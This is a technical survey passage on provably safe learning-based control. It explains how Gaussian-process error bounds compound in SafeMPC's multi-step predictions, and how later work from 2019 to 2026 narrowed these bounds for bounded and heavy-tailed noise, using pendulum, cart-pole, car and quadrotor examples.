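The proofs also relied on facts the designer had to supply. Both the HJ methods and the Lyapunov method assume that sensors measure the full state and that the model error is a fixed function of the state (and, for Berkenkamp and colleagues, the input) with a limited rate of change. Switching on a fan mid-flight violates the assumption that this function is fixed. Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input to the GP if conditions drift slowly. Their probabilities hold if the true error is a random draw from their GP. They refit the kernel's settings to each new batch of flight data, and only then can contradictory data widen the intervals. The overly large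 second safe sets in both quadrotor studies came from GPs fitted to the first batch of flight data.

The method of Berkenkamp and colleagues requires the limit $B$, the Lipschitz constants, a Lyapunov function and a policy that is already safe near the goal. The Lyapunov function can come from the system's energy or from the cost function that the policy minimizes, and the initial policy can come from the physical model. The designer has no such source for $B$ or for the Lipschitz constant of the model error. Both describe an unknown function, and the designer has to specify them before taking any measurements.

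## 2018 and 2019: predictions over many steps and the cost of a long horizon

A GP error bound limits how wrong a prediction can be when the engineer knows the present state exactly. The HJ and Lyapunov methods apply such a bound at each point of a grid, which restricts them to systems with few state variables. Model predictive control (MPC) needs no grid. It plans a short sequence of inputs from the present state, applies the first, and plans again from the resulting state. But to prove a plan safe, the engineer has to know where the system might be at each step, and from the second step on, the prediction starts from an uncertain state. In 2018 Koller and colleagues published SafeMPC, a method for handling this. In their pendulum experiments, plans of five steps already worked worse than plans of four because the predicted uncertainty had grown too large.

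### How errors compound

Take a system with one state variable whose dynamics have Lipschitz constant $L$, so that two states a distance $r$ apart are at most $Lr$ apart one step later. Suppose the prediction is off by at most $r_k$ after $k$ steps. One step later, this error has grown to at most $Lr_k$, and the model has added a new error of at most $\beta\sigma$. The half-width of the guaranteed interval therefore follows

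$$r_{k+1}=L\,r_k+\beta\sigma,\quad r_0=0,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad r_k=\beta\sigma\,\frac{L^k-1}{L-1}.$$

With $\sigma=0.01$ at every step, the half-widths are:

| Steps ahead | $L=1.2$, $\beta=2$ | $L=1.2$, $\beta=10$ | $L=0.8$, $\beta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.044 | 0.220 | 0.036 |
| 3 | 0.073 | 0.364 | 0.049 |
| 4 | 0.107 | 0.537 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.149 | 0.744 | 0.067 |
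| 10 | 0.519 | 2.596 | 0.089 |

When $L$ is above 1, the half-width grows exponentially with the horizon. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives essentially the same rate, $\epsilon L^H/(L-1)$ for a one-step error $\epsilon$ and a horizon of $H$ steps. If better data halve σ, then at $L=1.2$ and $\beta=2$ the engineer can plan only two more steps before the half-width exceeds 0.149 again. When $L$ is below 1, old errors shrink as new ones arrive, and the half-width never exceeds $\beta\sigma/(1-L)$, which is 0.1 in the last column.

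Errors also compound in learned models that come with no proof. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) proposed training a model that takes a whole sequence of actions and directly outputs the result, so that it never has to start from its own predictions. But Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC* that the function such a model has to learn is more nonlinear and has more inputs. For a system with two state variables and one control input, a one-step model has three inputs and a five-step model has seven.

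### The wrapping effect

With several state variables, the analysis has to enclose a set of states in a simple shape at every step, and this shape can grow even if the model is perfect and $L$ is 1. For example, if the initial set is a square from −1 to 1 in each of two variables and the dynamics rotate every state by 45 degrees around the origin, the true set after one step is a square with its corners on the axes, at a distance of $\sqrt2$ from the origin. The smallest upright box around it has half-width $\sqrt2$. The analysis continues from this whole box, including corners that the system cannot reach, so the next step widens the box by another factor of $\sqrt2$. After eight steps, the system has made one full turn and the true set is the original square again, but the box is 16 times as wide as that square and has 256 times its area.

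This growth is called the wrapping effect, and researchers struggled with it long before they applied guaranteed bounds to learned models. The 2014 survey *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* lists a 1998 paper by Wolfgang Kühn on computing orbits without the wrapping effect.

One remedy is to use a shape that can rotate with the set. A zonotope is defined by a centre and a list of line segments, called generators. It contains every point that can be reached from the centre by moving a permitted amount along each generator. As *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) explains, a linear map turns a zonotope into another zonotope exactly, so rotation adds no overestimate. However, the number of generators grows whenever the analysis adds a new uncertainty, so long predictions need more computation.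 Ellipsoids also map exactly under linear dynamics, and their description stays the same size over any number of steps, but the sum of two ellipsoids is usually not an ellipsoid. SafeMPC uses ellipsoids and approximates these sums.

### One fixed error counted as many

The model error is one fixed function, so the errors at different steps are related. The recursion does not account for this and allows the model to err upwards at one step and downwards at the next. *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis* (Lew and Pavone, 2020) gives the example of a system that follows $x_{k+1}=\theta x_k$ from $x_0=1$, where the unknown θ is either 1 or 2. After two steps, the state is 1 or 4. An analysis that lets θ change between steps also includes 2, which the system cannot reach in two steps.

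In their example, the extra value does not widen an interval around the reachable states, because 2 lies between 1 and 4. The loss is much larger when successive errors would cancel. Suppose $x_{k+1}=-x_k+g$, with $g$ an unknown constant between −0.02 and 0.02, and the system starts at zero. The state then alternates between $g$ and zero, so it stays within 0.02 of its start. If the analysis lets $g$ change at each step, its bound on that distance grows to 0.1 after five steps and 1 after fifty.

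Treating the errors as independent random numbers is worse, because it can make the analysis unsound. If the system is $x_{k+1}=x_k+g$ and $g$ is 0.02, the state moves by 0.1 in five steps. The sum of five independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.02, has a standard deviation of only 0.045, because the errors partly cancel. According to the 2024 paper by Prajapat and colleagues, a standard way of predicting with GPs in MPC assumes this kind of independence between successive steps. Koller and colleagues stress that SafeMPC does not. SafeMPC assumes the worst-case error at every step, which covers any relation between the errors but can be far too cautious.

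HJ reachability has the same weakness. Lew and Pavone note that it proceeds one time step at a time, so it cannot represent a parameter that stays constant along a trajectory. Adding the parameter to the state avoids this problem but adds a dimension to the grid.

### SafeMPC's ellipsoids

An ellipsoid with centre $p$ and shape matrix $Q$ contains the states $x$ with $(x-p)^{\top}Q^{-1}(x-p)\le 1$. With one variable, this is an interval of half-width $\sqrt Q$. SafeMPC takes an input $u$ and an ellipsoid that contains the present state, and computes another ellipsoid that contains the next state.

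It first replaces the physics model $h$ with its linear approximation at $p$, whose slope is a matrix $A$, and uses the GP's correction at the centre for the whole ellipsoid. The result is an ellipsoid with centre $h(p,u)+\mu(p,u)$ and shape $AQA^{\top}$. The true next state can differ from this approximation, in each variable, by at most

$$d=\beta\,\sigma(p,u)+\tfrac12 L_{\nabla h}\,l^2+L_g\,l,$$

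where $l$ is the distance from the centre to the farthest point of the ellipsoid. The first term is the GP's possible error at the centre. The second allows for the curvature of $h$, since $L_{\nabla h}$ is the largest rate at which the slope of $h$ can change. The third allows for the change in the unknown model error $g$ between the centre and other points, which its Lipschitz constant $L_g$ limits.

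The limits for the separate variables form a box. SafeMPC encloses the box in a second ellipsoid, which for two variables has at least 57% more area. It then has to add this ellipsoid to the first one. If their shape matrices are $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, an ellipsoid with the shape

$$Q_+=(1+c^{-1})\,Q_1+(1+c)\,Q_2$$

contains the sum for any positive $c$. Koller and colleagues choose $c=\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}Q_1/\operatorname{tr}Q_2}$, which makes the trace of $Q_+$ as small as possible. For two intervals or two circles, this sum is exact. But if one ellipse reaches 1 horizontally and 0.1 vertically and the other is the same ellipse turned upright, the true sum reaches 1.1 along each axis. The formula gives a circle with a radius of 1.42.

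With one variable, the whole procedure reduces to

$$r_{k+1}=(|A|+L_g)\,r_k+\beta\sigma+\tfrac12 L_{\nabla h}\,r_k^2 .$$

This is the earlier recursion with $L=|A|+L_g$ and an additional quadratic term. If $L$ is 1.2 and $L_{\nabla h}$ is 1, the quadratic term raises the half-width after five steps from 0.149 to 0.160 for β = 2, and from 0.744 to 1.10 for β = 10. Increasing β fivefold therefore makes the final interval almost seven times as wide.

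The longer paper by Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, adds a variant that also linearizes the GP's prediction. Suppose $A=1$ and the learned correction has a slope of −0.2, so it pulls neighbouring states together. The original version ignores the slope's sign and counts it as possible error, so it multiplies the half-width by 1.2 per step. The variant includes the slope in the linear part, so it multiplies the half-width by 0.8, plus an allowance for how fast σ changes. The variant also replaces $L_g$, a property of an unknown function, with constants of the functions $h$, μ and σ, which the engineer can inspect. The proof still needs the limit $B$ on the RKHS norm to justify β.

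Feedback can also reduce the growth. By the time the controller applies the later inputs in a plan, it will have seen the actual state and can correct for it. SafeMPC therefore plans inputs of the form $u=K(x-p)+k$, where $k$ is the planned input and $K$ sets how strongly the controller corrects when the state $x$ is away from the centre $p$. If an input moves the next state by its own value and $g$ does not depend on the input, $K=-0.4$ lowers $L$ from 1.2 to 0.8, as in the last column of the table. These corrections use part of the available input, so a car that may have to brake harder than planned cannot plan to brake at full strength. Koller and colleagues fix $K$ beforehand and optimize only $k$, because optimizing both was numerically difficult and slow.

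### Always keeping a way back

SafeMPC assumes a region $\mathcal X_{\text{safe}}$ in which a backup controller can already keep the system safe. At each step, it searches for a plan of $T$ inputs such that every ellipsoid lies within the permitted states, the last ellipsoid lies inside $\mathcal X_{\text{safe}}$, and every input the plan might use is permitted. If the search succeeds, SafeMPC applies the first input of the new plan. If it fails, SafeMPC applies the next input of the old plan, and once that plan has run out, the backup controller takes over.

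The safety theorem follows by induction. Suppose every ellipsoid contains the true state it is meant to contain. The system starts in $\mathcal X_{\text{safe}}$, where the backup controller suffices. If the controller has a valid plan at one step, then at the next step it either finds a new one or still has the rest of the old one, which leads back to $\mathcal X_{\text{safe}}$. So at every step the controller has a safe way back to $\mathcal X_{\text{safe}}$.

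The assumption about the ellipsoids holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. This probability covers all the plans the controller makes together, because the GP bound holds at all inputs at once.

The proof holds even when the controller cannot find a new plan. In that case, the system may have to follow an old plan back to the safe region, although a safe way forward exists.

### A separate plan for performance

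A racing driver may need to plan much further ahead for a turn than for an emergency manoeuvre. Koller and colleagues therefore make the controller plan two trajectories at once. The safety trajectory uses the ellipsoids and ends in $\mathcal X_{\text{safe}}$. The performance trajectory can be longer and uses an approximate prediction, with no guarantee, to estimate task performance. Both must start with the same input, so the controller picks the input with the best estimated performance among those from which it can prove a safe return.

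They give an example of why planning for performance first and then taking the nearest safe input is not enough. A system at position 0 can move to −1, stay, or move to 1. Position −1 has the highest reward but is forbidden, position 1 has a smaller reward, and all other positions have none. A planner that ignores the constraint chooses −1, and the nearest safe choice is to stay, so the system stays at 0 forever. A planner that optimizes the performance and safety trajectories together moves the system to 1. A safety filter that minimally changes each command can leave a system stuck in the same way, even if the filter's model is perfect.

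### The pendulum and the best horizon

Koller and colleagues first tested SafeMPC on a simulated pendulum like the one Berkenkamp and colleagues had used, with a linear physics model that again had too little mass and no friction. The GP started with 25 measurements collected inside the safe region under the backup controller. They wanted to learn as much as possible about the model error without letting the pendulum fall.

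In one version of the test, the pendulum could be set to any state before each measurement. SafeMPC chose the state and input with the greatest uncertainty among those from which it could prove a return to the safe region within $T$ steps. The test compared values of $T$ from 1 to 5. With $T=1$, SafeMPC could go only one step outside the safe region, and the information gained soon levelled off. The best result came with $T=4$. With $T=5$, exploration was too cautious because the uncertainty at the end of the plan was too large. In general, longer horizons gathered less information at first, when the model was poor, and overtook the shorter ones later.

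With a perfect model, a longer horizon could never be a disadvantage. Any safe return in four steps is also a safe return in five, since the backup controller can hold the pendulum in the safe region for the additional step. But SafeMPC has to fit a computed ellipsoid into that region, and the ellipsoid may no longer fit after another step. The fifth step is therefore a disadvantage only because the analysis is conservative.

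In a second version, the pendulum moved continuously for 200 steps without resets. The best horizon was again 4, and 5 was slightly worse. Horizons of 3 and 4 had yielded similar amounts of information after 50 steps, but a horizon of 4 had yielded clearly more after 200. A performance trajectory improved exploration at every horizon except 1. Koller and colleagues suggest adjusting the horizon during operation, for example by lengthening it when the current one stops yielding new information.

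### The cart and the pole

In the 2019 paper, Koller and colleagues also had SafeMPC learn to move a simulated cart carrying an upright pole from position −2 to 2.6, on a rail that ended at 3.0, without letting the pole hit the floor. The GP started with no measurements. The controller had eight episodes of 50 steps each, and the experimenters repeated the procedure six times.

The experiment compared SafeMPC, using two-step safety plans, with cautious MPC, which plans only the performance trajectory and enforces the constraints approximately. The cost measures how far the cart was from its goal during the last episode, so lower is better. The averages include only runs that did not fail.

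| Steps in performance plan | Cautious MPC: failed runs | Cautious MPC: cost | SafeMPC: failed runs | SafeMPC: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 282 | 0% | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 164 | 0% | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 153 | 0% | 163 |

SafeMPC never failed, and with a performance plan of 15 steps its cost was only 7% higher. With shorter performance plans, it stayed safe but did the task badly. Without any performance plan, it found no reasonable strategy. The cautious controller failed with a five-step horizon because its predictions were too short to detect danger. With 15 steps, it failed because it sometimes found no plan that met the constraints and had no backup plan for returning to safety.

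As the cart learned, its performance fluctuated more between episodes with safety plans of three or four steps than with plans of one or two. Koller and colleagues suspect that longer plans allowed more aggressive manoeuvres, so the controller had to retreat and recover more often.

The comparison is good evidence that planning a way back prevents crashes, but weaker evidence of how rare the remaining crashes would be. Each setting had 48 runs, and a controller that fails in 2% of independent runs would complete 48 in a row more than a third of the time. The experimenters also designed the 2019 paper's backup controllers from a linear approximation of the true system. An engineer who is still learning the dynamics would not have that approximation.

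### Fourteen steps

*Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) later tested SafeMPC's predictions over a longer horizon, in a simulation of a car changing lanes. The GP learned how heading and steering angle affect the car's motion from 45 noise-free measurements. The manoeuvre took 51 steps of 60 milliseconds, or about three seconds. SafeMPC's ellipsoids became extremely conservative within 14 steps, or less than one second, and after that they were too large to compute with.

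Prajapat and colleagues blame the assumption of a new worst-case error at every step. Their method samples whole functions from the GP, so each simulated car keeps the same model error throughout, and it produced usable sets for the entire manoeuvre. Part of the improvement may also come from how they handled the small error that remained. They chose a feedback law and a way of measuring distance that brought $L$ down to 1.0016. With this $L$, the recursion multiplies a one-step error by about 53 over 51 steps, compared with about 55,000 for $L=1.2$.

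*A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (2025) still builds on step-by-step worst-case prediction because this approach can give strong guarantees and run efficiently.

### A β of 2

In their proof, Koller and colleagues use the same β as Berkenkamp and colleagues. This β depends on the assumed $B$, the noise and the data. In the experiments of both SafeMPC papers, they follow Berkenkamp and colleagues in setting β to 2, because the theoretical value "can be conservative". The choice of β affects a multi-step method more than a one-step check. Suppose $L=1.2$, σ is 0.01, and the final interval must fit in a safe region that extends 0.2 to either side of its centre. The controller can plan six steps ahead with β at 2, but only one with β at 10, because the interval is then too wide after two steps.

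The induction still works with β at 2, because it only needs ellipsoids that contain the true state. But there is no longer a reason to believe that they contain it with probability $1-\delta$. The theoretical β is never smaller than $B$, so a β of 2 can meet the formula only if the model error has a norm below 2 and the noise term is also small enough. Koller and colleagues did not derive the value from limits on either one. The theorem therefore guarantees safety if the model error never exceeds 2σ at the inputs that matter, and Koller and colleagues assume in their experiments that this condition holds.

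As a Bayesian credible interval, ±2σ has about 95% coverage for a single prediction. A four-step plan for the pendulum needs eight predictions, for the angle and the angular velocity at each step. If they were independent, all eight intervals would contain the true values only 69% of the time. In practice, the ellipsoids probably contain the true state more often than that, because the Lipschitz terms and the inexact sums make them larger than necessary. This may be one reason the cart never crashed, but it does not give a value for δ.

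Scampicchio and colleagues write that the GP bounds behind such methods are often hard to obtain or too large for practical use. The pendulum results therefore probably understate how conservative a fully proved SafeMPC would be, because with a larger β the ellipsoids would have outgrown the safe region sooner. The best horizon might well have been shorter than four steps.

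## 2019 to 2026: narrower provable error bounds for learned models

SafeMPC's experiments used a β of 2 because the value in the proof would have made the ellipsoids too large. From 2019 on, several groups tried to make the provable value small enough to use. They tightened the proofs and replaced vague assumptions about the measurement noise with more exact ones. For noise with a known hard limit, a paper from March 2026 gives the narrowest bound possible, so only more data or stronger assumptions can narrow it further.

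### The factor of 2018, term by term

The factor that Koller and colleagues use in their proof is

$$\beta=B+4s\sqrt{\gamma+1+\ln(1/\delta)} .$$

As before, $B$ bounds the RKHS norm of the model error, $s$ is the noise level and δ is the permitted failure probability. The information capacity γ is the most information that any $n$ measurements could give about the function. For a GP, the information in a particular data set is $\tfrac12\ln\det(I+K/s^2)$. With $k(x,x)=1$ and $s=0.1$, one braking test gives 2.3 nats and nine tests at unrelated road temperatures give about 21. A hundred tests at the same temperature give only 4.6, because each test after the first few adds little.

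With $B=1$, $s=0.1$, $\gamma=20$ and $\delta=0.01$, β is 3.02. If the engineer assumes $B=5$, β rises to 7.02. Keeping $B=1$ and lowering δ to 0.0001 for more certainty raises β only to 3.20.

γ can become large, although Berkenkamp and colleagues note that for common kernels it grows more slowly than the number of measurements. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes (2016)* points out that a function that may change rapidly between states has a larger information capacity γ than a smooth one. Halving the kernel's range makes room for about twice as many unrelated input points along each axis, or about 16 times as many in four input dimensions. Koller and colleagues also count every predicted variable separately, so 100 measured transitions of a system with two state variables count as 200 samples.

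Factors of this kind come from research on bandits, problems in which an algorithm repeatedly picks an input and receives a noisy reward. Srinivas, Krause and colleagues proved a bound with $\beta^2=2B^2+300\,\gamma\ln^3(n/\delta)$ in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2010). With the numbers above and 100 measurements, β is about 2,200. Chowdhury and Gopalan lowered β to $B+s\sqrt{2(\gamma+1+\ln(1/\delta))}$ in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (2017), which gives 1.7 for the same example. The 2018 factor has the same form with a larger constant.

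These numbers are not directly comparable, because each β has to be read together with the σ it multiplies. Chowdhury and Gopalan set $\rho^2$, the noise variance entered into the GP formulas, slightly above 1 however small the real noise is, which makes σ larger. Combining a β of this form with the real noise variance can make the bound unsound. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with $s=0.01$ and the engineer tests 100 times at one temperature. The GP's error there is almost exactly σ times a standard normal number, so 99% certainty requires a β of at least 2.58. The 2018 formula gives 1.2, even when γ is 20.

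Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis of 2013, *Online learning for linearly parametrized control problems*, contains a factor that is valid for every ρ:

$$\beta=B+\frac{s}{\rho}\sqrt{\ln\det(I+K/\rho^2)+2\ln(1/\delta)} .$$

With $\rho=s=0.1$, $B=1$, $\delta=0.01$ and 20 units of information in the data, β is 8.0. For a GP that uses the true noise variance, this is a more realistic provable value than 3.02, and it is four times the value of 2 used in the experiments.

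The thesis also uses the information in the actual data instead of the maximum γ. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) likewise computes its factor from the kernel matrix of the measured inputs. For example, if 20 unrelated temperatures are available, the most informative way to distribute 100 tests gives 62 units of information, and the square root in the formula is 11.6. If the engineer made all 100 tests at one temperature, the square root is 4.3.

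### Covering every input with a grid

A uniform error bound has to hold at infinitely many inputs at once. *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2019) proves such a bound with a finite grid and a continuity argument. The proof assumes that the function is a random draw from the GP, so its error at any single input is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. It uses $M$ grid points, spaced so that every input lies close to one of them, and allows each point a failure probability of $\delta/M$. Multiplying σ by $\sqrt{2\ln(M/\delta)}$ then gives a bound that holds at all grid points together with probability at least $1-\delta$. Between the points, the function, its prediction and σ can change only at a limited rate, so adding a small term extends the bound to all other inputs.

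With a δ of 0.01, the factor is 4.8 for 1,000 grid points and 6.1 for a million. The grid can be extremely fine because it exists only in the proof, and nobody has to compute anything at its points. Neither $B$ nor γ appears, but the guarantee is an average over random functions, so it has the drawbacks of assuming that the function is random.

Other parts of a safety analysis do need computation at every grid point, and there β affects the amount of computation. Zhao, He and Liu (2023), in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models*, keep a robot safe by requiring that a function of its state, the safety index, never rise above zero. Like Berkenkamp and colleagues with the Lyapunov function, they allow a margin proportional to $\beta\sigma$ and check a grid of states. They collect a measurement at every grid point. Once β is large,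 the grid spacing that their theorem permits is proportional to $1/\beta^2$. Their test arm has two joints and therefore four state variables, so doubling β requires at least 256 times as many grid points. They also assume noiseless measurements.

### Separating missing data from noise

When $k(x,x)=1$ and $B=1$, the norm limit alone implies that the function stays between −1 and 1 everywhere. At an input far from all data, σ is 1, so a β of 8 gives a bound of ±8. The extra width allows for measurement noise, even though no measurement affects the prediction there.

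Teutsch and colleagues remove this surplus. The GP's prediction is a weighted sum of the measurements, $\mu(x)=\sum_i h_i(x)\,y_i$, with weights $h(x)=(K+\rho^2I)^{-1}\mathbf k(x)$. Each $y_i$ is the true value $f(x_i)$ plus noise $m_i$, so the error splits into two parts:

$$f(x)-\mu(x)=\Big[f(x)-\sum_i h_i(x)f(x_i)\Big]-\sum_i h_i(x)\,m_i .$$

The bracketed term would remain even if every measurement were exact. It is at most $B\tilde\sigma(x)$, where $\tilde\sigma^2=\sigma^2-\rho^2\|h\|_2^2$ and $\|h\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The last sum contains only noise, and it vanishes far from the data because the weights go to zero there.

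For noise with Gaussian-like tails, Teutsch and colleagues prove that the noise part is at most

$$\sqrt{2\ln(4Z/\delta)}\;s\,\|h(x)\|_2$$

plus a small term for the gaps in a grid, where $Z$ is the number of points in the grid. (This is the version for one fixed data set; a bound for every stage of data collection has a somewhat larger logarithm.) They take the grid argument from Lederer and colleagues but assume a limit $B$ instead of a random function. If one input variable ranges over 10 units and every input must lie within 0.01 of a grid point, 501 points are enough, and with a δ of 0.001 the factor is 5.4. With three such variables $Z$ is more than a million times larger, but the factor is only 7.6.

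In 2021, Fiedler and colleagues had already published a bound that separates the two parts. They bound the noise sum by the length of the weight vector times the length of the noise vector, which covers all inputs without a grid. But this product also allows for noise that lines up with the weights at every input at once, which random noise practically never does. The length of the noise vector grows with the number of measurements $n$, so their factor is $\sqrt{n+2\sqrt{n\ln(1/\delta)}+2\ln(1/\delta)}$. At a δ of 0.001, this factor is 6.4 for 10 measurements and 34 for 1,000. For the one-variable experiments of Teutsch and colleagues at a medium noise level, the newer factor is about 8 for 10 measurements and 9 for 1,000.

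The separation also makes it possible to treat other kinds of noise, because only the last sum has to change. With 501 grid points and a δ of 0.001, leaving out the small grid terms, the noise part is:

| What the engineer knows about the noise | Bound on the noise part |
|---|---|
| Tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, level $s$ | $5.4\,s\,\Vert h\Vert_2$ |
| Hard limit $\bar w$, standard deviation $s$ | $5.4\,s\,\Vert h\Vert_2+9.7\,\bar w\,\Vert h\Vert_\infty$, or $5.4\,\bar w\,\Vert h\Vert_2$ if that is smaller |
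| Tails that fall off exponentially, with scale parameters $v$ and $a$ | the larger of $5.4\,v\,\Vert h\Vert_2$ and $29\,a\,\Vert h\Vert_\infty$ |
| Standard deviation $s$ only | $1{,}001\,s\,\Vert h\Vert_2$ |

Here $\|h\|_\infty$ is the largest single weight. Suppose the prediction is a plain average of 100 measurements whose noise has a hard limit of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise part of the bound is 0.27 using the limit alone and 0.10 using the standard deviation as well. If the engineer knows only the standard deviation, the noise part is 10, which is too large to be useful. Teutsch and colleagues acknowledge that their variance-only bound can easily become very large. In that case they suggest no longer requiring the bound to hold uniformly over all inputs, which weakens the guarantee.

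They also allow correlated noise, such as wind that lasts for several measurements, if the engineer can put an upper limit on the correlations. Averaging then helps less, and if every measurement has the same random offset, it does not reduce the noise part at all.

In simulations with one to three input variables and up to 1,000 measurements, the new bound enclosed a smaller region than Abbasi-Yadkori's in every setting. The advantage grew with the number of variables because most of a larger space is unexplored, and the older bound's allowance for noise is unnecessary there. Fiedler and colleagues' bound was up to 7.5% narrower than the new bound on average with few measurements, but much wider with many.

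Teutsch and colleagues also tested how the bounds affect a controller. The controller had to keep the next state of a system with one state variable from falling below a limit, using an input of limited size. The system's unknown part was $f(x)=e^{-x^2}\sin(10x)$. They measured the share of 1,000 states at which the controller could find an input that it could prove safe. Abbasi-Yadkori's bound gave the lowest share throughout. With few measurements, Fiedler and colleagues' bound beat the new one by less than 1.1%, but with many, the new bound gave the highest share and also the lowest control costs.

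With skewed, heavier-tailed noise, the bound for exponential tails let the controller find a provably safe input at 71.6% of the states after 1,000 measurements. With the variance-only bound or an older bound for heavy-tailed noise, the controller found none at any stage. With a variant that discards very large measurements, it found some at first but none after 50 measurements, because the bound became more conservative.

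This benchmark ranks the bounds by width but does not show that any of them was valid for this system. Teutsch and colleagues assume that the norm of $f$ is at most $B=1$. However, $f$ is about 0.97 at $x=0.16$ and −0.97 at $x=-0.16$, and these two inputs are uncorrelated under their kernel, so the norm is at least 1.37. All three methods in the main comparison used the same $B$, so the ranking probably still holds, but each would have certified fewer states with a valid $B$.

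### Noise with a hard limit

If a sensor's data sheet gives a limit on measurement error, an engineer who trusts that limit can bound the model's error without using probabilities. The bound only has to hold for all functions that have a norm of at most $B$ and pass within the limit of every measurement, so it has no failure probability δ.

*Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise* (Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones, 2021) gave a formula for a provable error bound. The bound is the sum of a limit on the error that would remain with exact measurements and a limit on the effect of the noise. *Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise with Applications to Safety Certification* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) refined this bound. Its noise term is $\bar w\sum_i|h_i(x)|$, where $\bar w$ is the noise limit and $h_i(x)$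 is the weight of measurement $i$ in the prediction at $x$. This term covers the case where every measurement is off by the full $\bar w$ in the most harmful direction. If the prediction is an average of 100 measurements and $\bar w = 0.5$, the term is 0.5, the same as for one measurement. The paper also gives a probabilistic version with a smaller noise term, but it holds at only one input at a time.

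Adding the two limits is simple but gives a wider error bound than necessary. Once the measurements are fixed, the function determines the noise, since $m_i=y_i-f(x_i)$. The function that causes the largest error in one term is usually incompatible with the noise that causes the largest error in the other. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Scharnhorst, Maddalena and colleagues, 2023) searches for the worst function and the worst noise together. This search is a convex optimization problem, so a computer can find the exact answer, but it has to solve the problem again for every input.

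### The narrowest bound and its GP form

Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, found a way to write the exact answer with ordinary GP formulas. For a function with one output, the upper bound at an input $x$ is the solution of

$$\max_{f,\,w}\ f(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x_i)+w_i=y_i,\quad |w_i|\le\bar w_i,\quad \|f\|_k\le B .$$

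The lower bound is the corresponding minimum. The difficulty is that there is a separate limit for every measurement. Lahr and colleagues combine all the limits into one. They choose a positive number $\nu_i$ for each measurement, square the limits, divide those on the noise by $\nu_i^2$ and add everything up:

$$\|f\|_k^2+\sum_i\frac{(y_i-f(x_i))^2}{\nu_i^2}\ \le\ B^2+\sum_i\frac{\bar w_i^2}{\nu_i^2} .$$

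Every function that respects the separate limits also satisfies the combined one. The combined limit may admit other functions as well, so the maximum over this larger set can be too high but never too low. The larger set is an ellipsoid in the space of functions, and its centre is the GP's prediction. Its highest value at $x$ therefore has a closed form:

$$\mu_\nu(x)+\beta_\nu\,\sigma_\nu(x),\qquad \beta_\nu^2=B^2+\sum_i\frac{\bar w_i^2}{\nu_i^2}-\mathbf y^{\top}(K+N_\nu)^{-1}\mathbf y .$$

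$N_\nu$ is the diagonal matrix of the $\nu_i^2$, and $\mu_\nu$ and $\sigma_\nu$ are given by the usual GP formulas with $N_\nu$ in place of $s^2I$. The bound is valid for any positive noise variances, so they don't have to describe the real noise, and the engineer can choose the values that make the bound narrowest.

The narrowest of these bounds equals the exact solution of the original problem, by a theorem called strong duality. Because the problem is convex and the true function satisfies all the limits with room to spare, some choice of the $\nu_i$ makes the enlarged set reach no higher at $x$ than the original one. If the best value lies at zero or infinity, the bound only approaches the exact one. Lahr and colleagues also prove that any point where the slope is zero is a global minimum, so a simple downhill search cannot get stuck at a poor local minimum.

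Take the braking car again, with $k(x,x)=1$ and $B=3$, so that the correction to the nominal 8 m/s² is within ±3 before any test. One test measures a correction of zero, and the accelerometer is never off by more than 0.5 m/s². At another temperature, whose kernel value with the tested one is 0.6, the best ν is about 0.54:

| ν | Bound at the tested temperature | Bound at the other temperature |
|---|---|---|
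| close to 0 | ±0.50 | grows without limit |
| 0.1 | ±0.58 | ±4.68 |
| 0.54 | ±1.49 | ±2.67 |
| 1 | ±2.15 | ±2.75 |
| very large | ±3.00 | ±3.00 |

The ±2.67 bound can be checked directly. The worst permitted function has a correction of 0.5 at the tested temperature, and the rest of its norm goes toward making the correction as large as possible at the other temperature, where it reaches $0.6\times0.5+0.8\sqrt{9-0.25}=2.67$. A smaller bound would exclude this function even though the data and assumptions allow it. The best ν differs between temperatures, so using a single fixed value, as earlier closed-form bounds did, makes the bound too conservative at some temperatures.

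Unlike the 2018 factor, $\beta_\nu^2$ depends on the measured values, which appear in its last term. Large measured corrections account for part of the norm that $B$ allows and leave less for the function to deviate elsewhere, so the bound narrows. If $\beta_\nu^2$ is negative for some choice of ν, no function meets the assumptions. In the example, a measured correction of 5 m/s² makes $\beta_\nu^2$ negative for some ν, which proves that $B$, the kernel or the noise limit is wrong.

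The method also covers functions with several outputs and noise limits that link several measurements. Lahr and colleagues tested it on a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. They wanted to bound the unmodelled part of its acceleration, in two directions, as a function of its tilt. Wind disturbed the measurements within an ellipse that extended 4.0 horizontally but only 0.5 vertically. The new method can use this ellipse directly. The older methods need a single limit that holds for all directions and tilts, so they have to use 4.0 throughout.

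In the table below, 0 is the narrowest possible bound and 1 is the bound without data. The figures are averages over 50 tilt angles, including both the upper and lower bounds in each direction.

| Method | Noise limit | Excess width, 100 points | Time | Excess width, 1,000 points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct solution of the full problem | ellipse | 0.00 | 0.66 s | 0.00 | 303 s |
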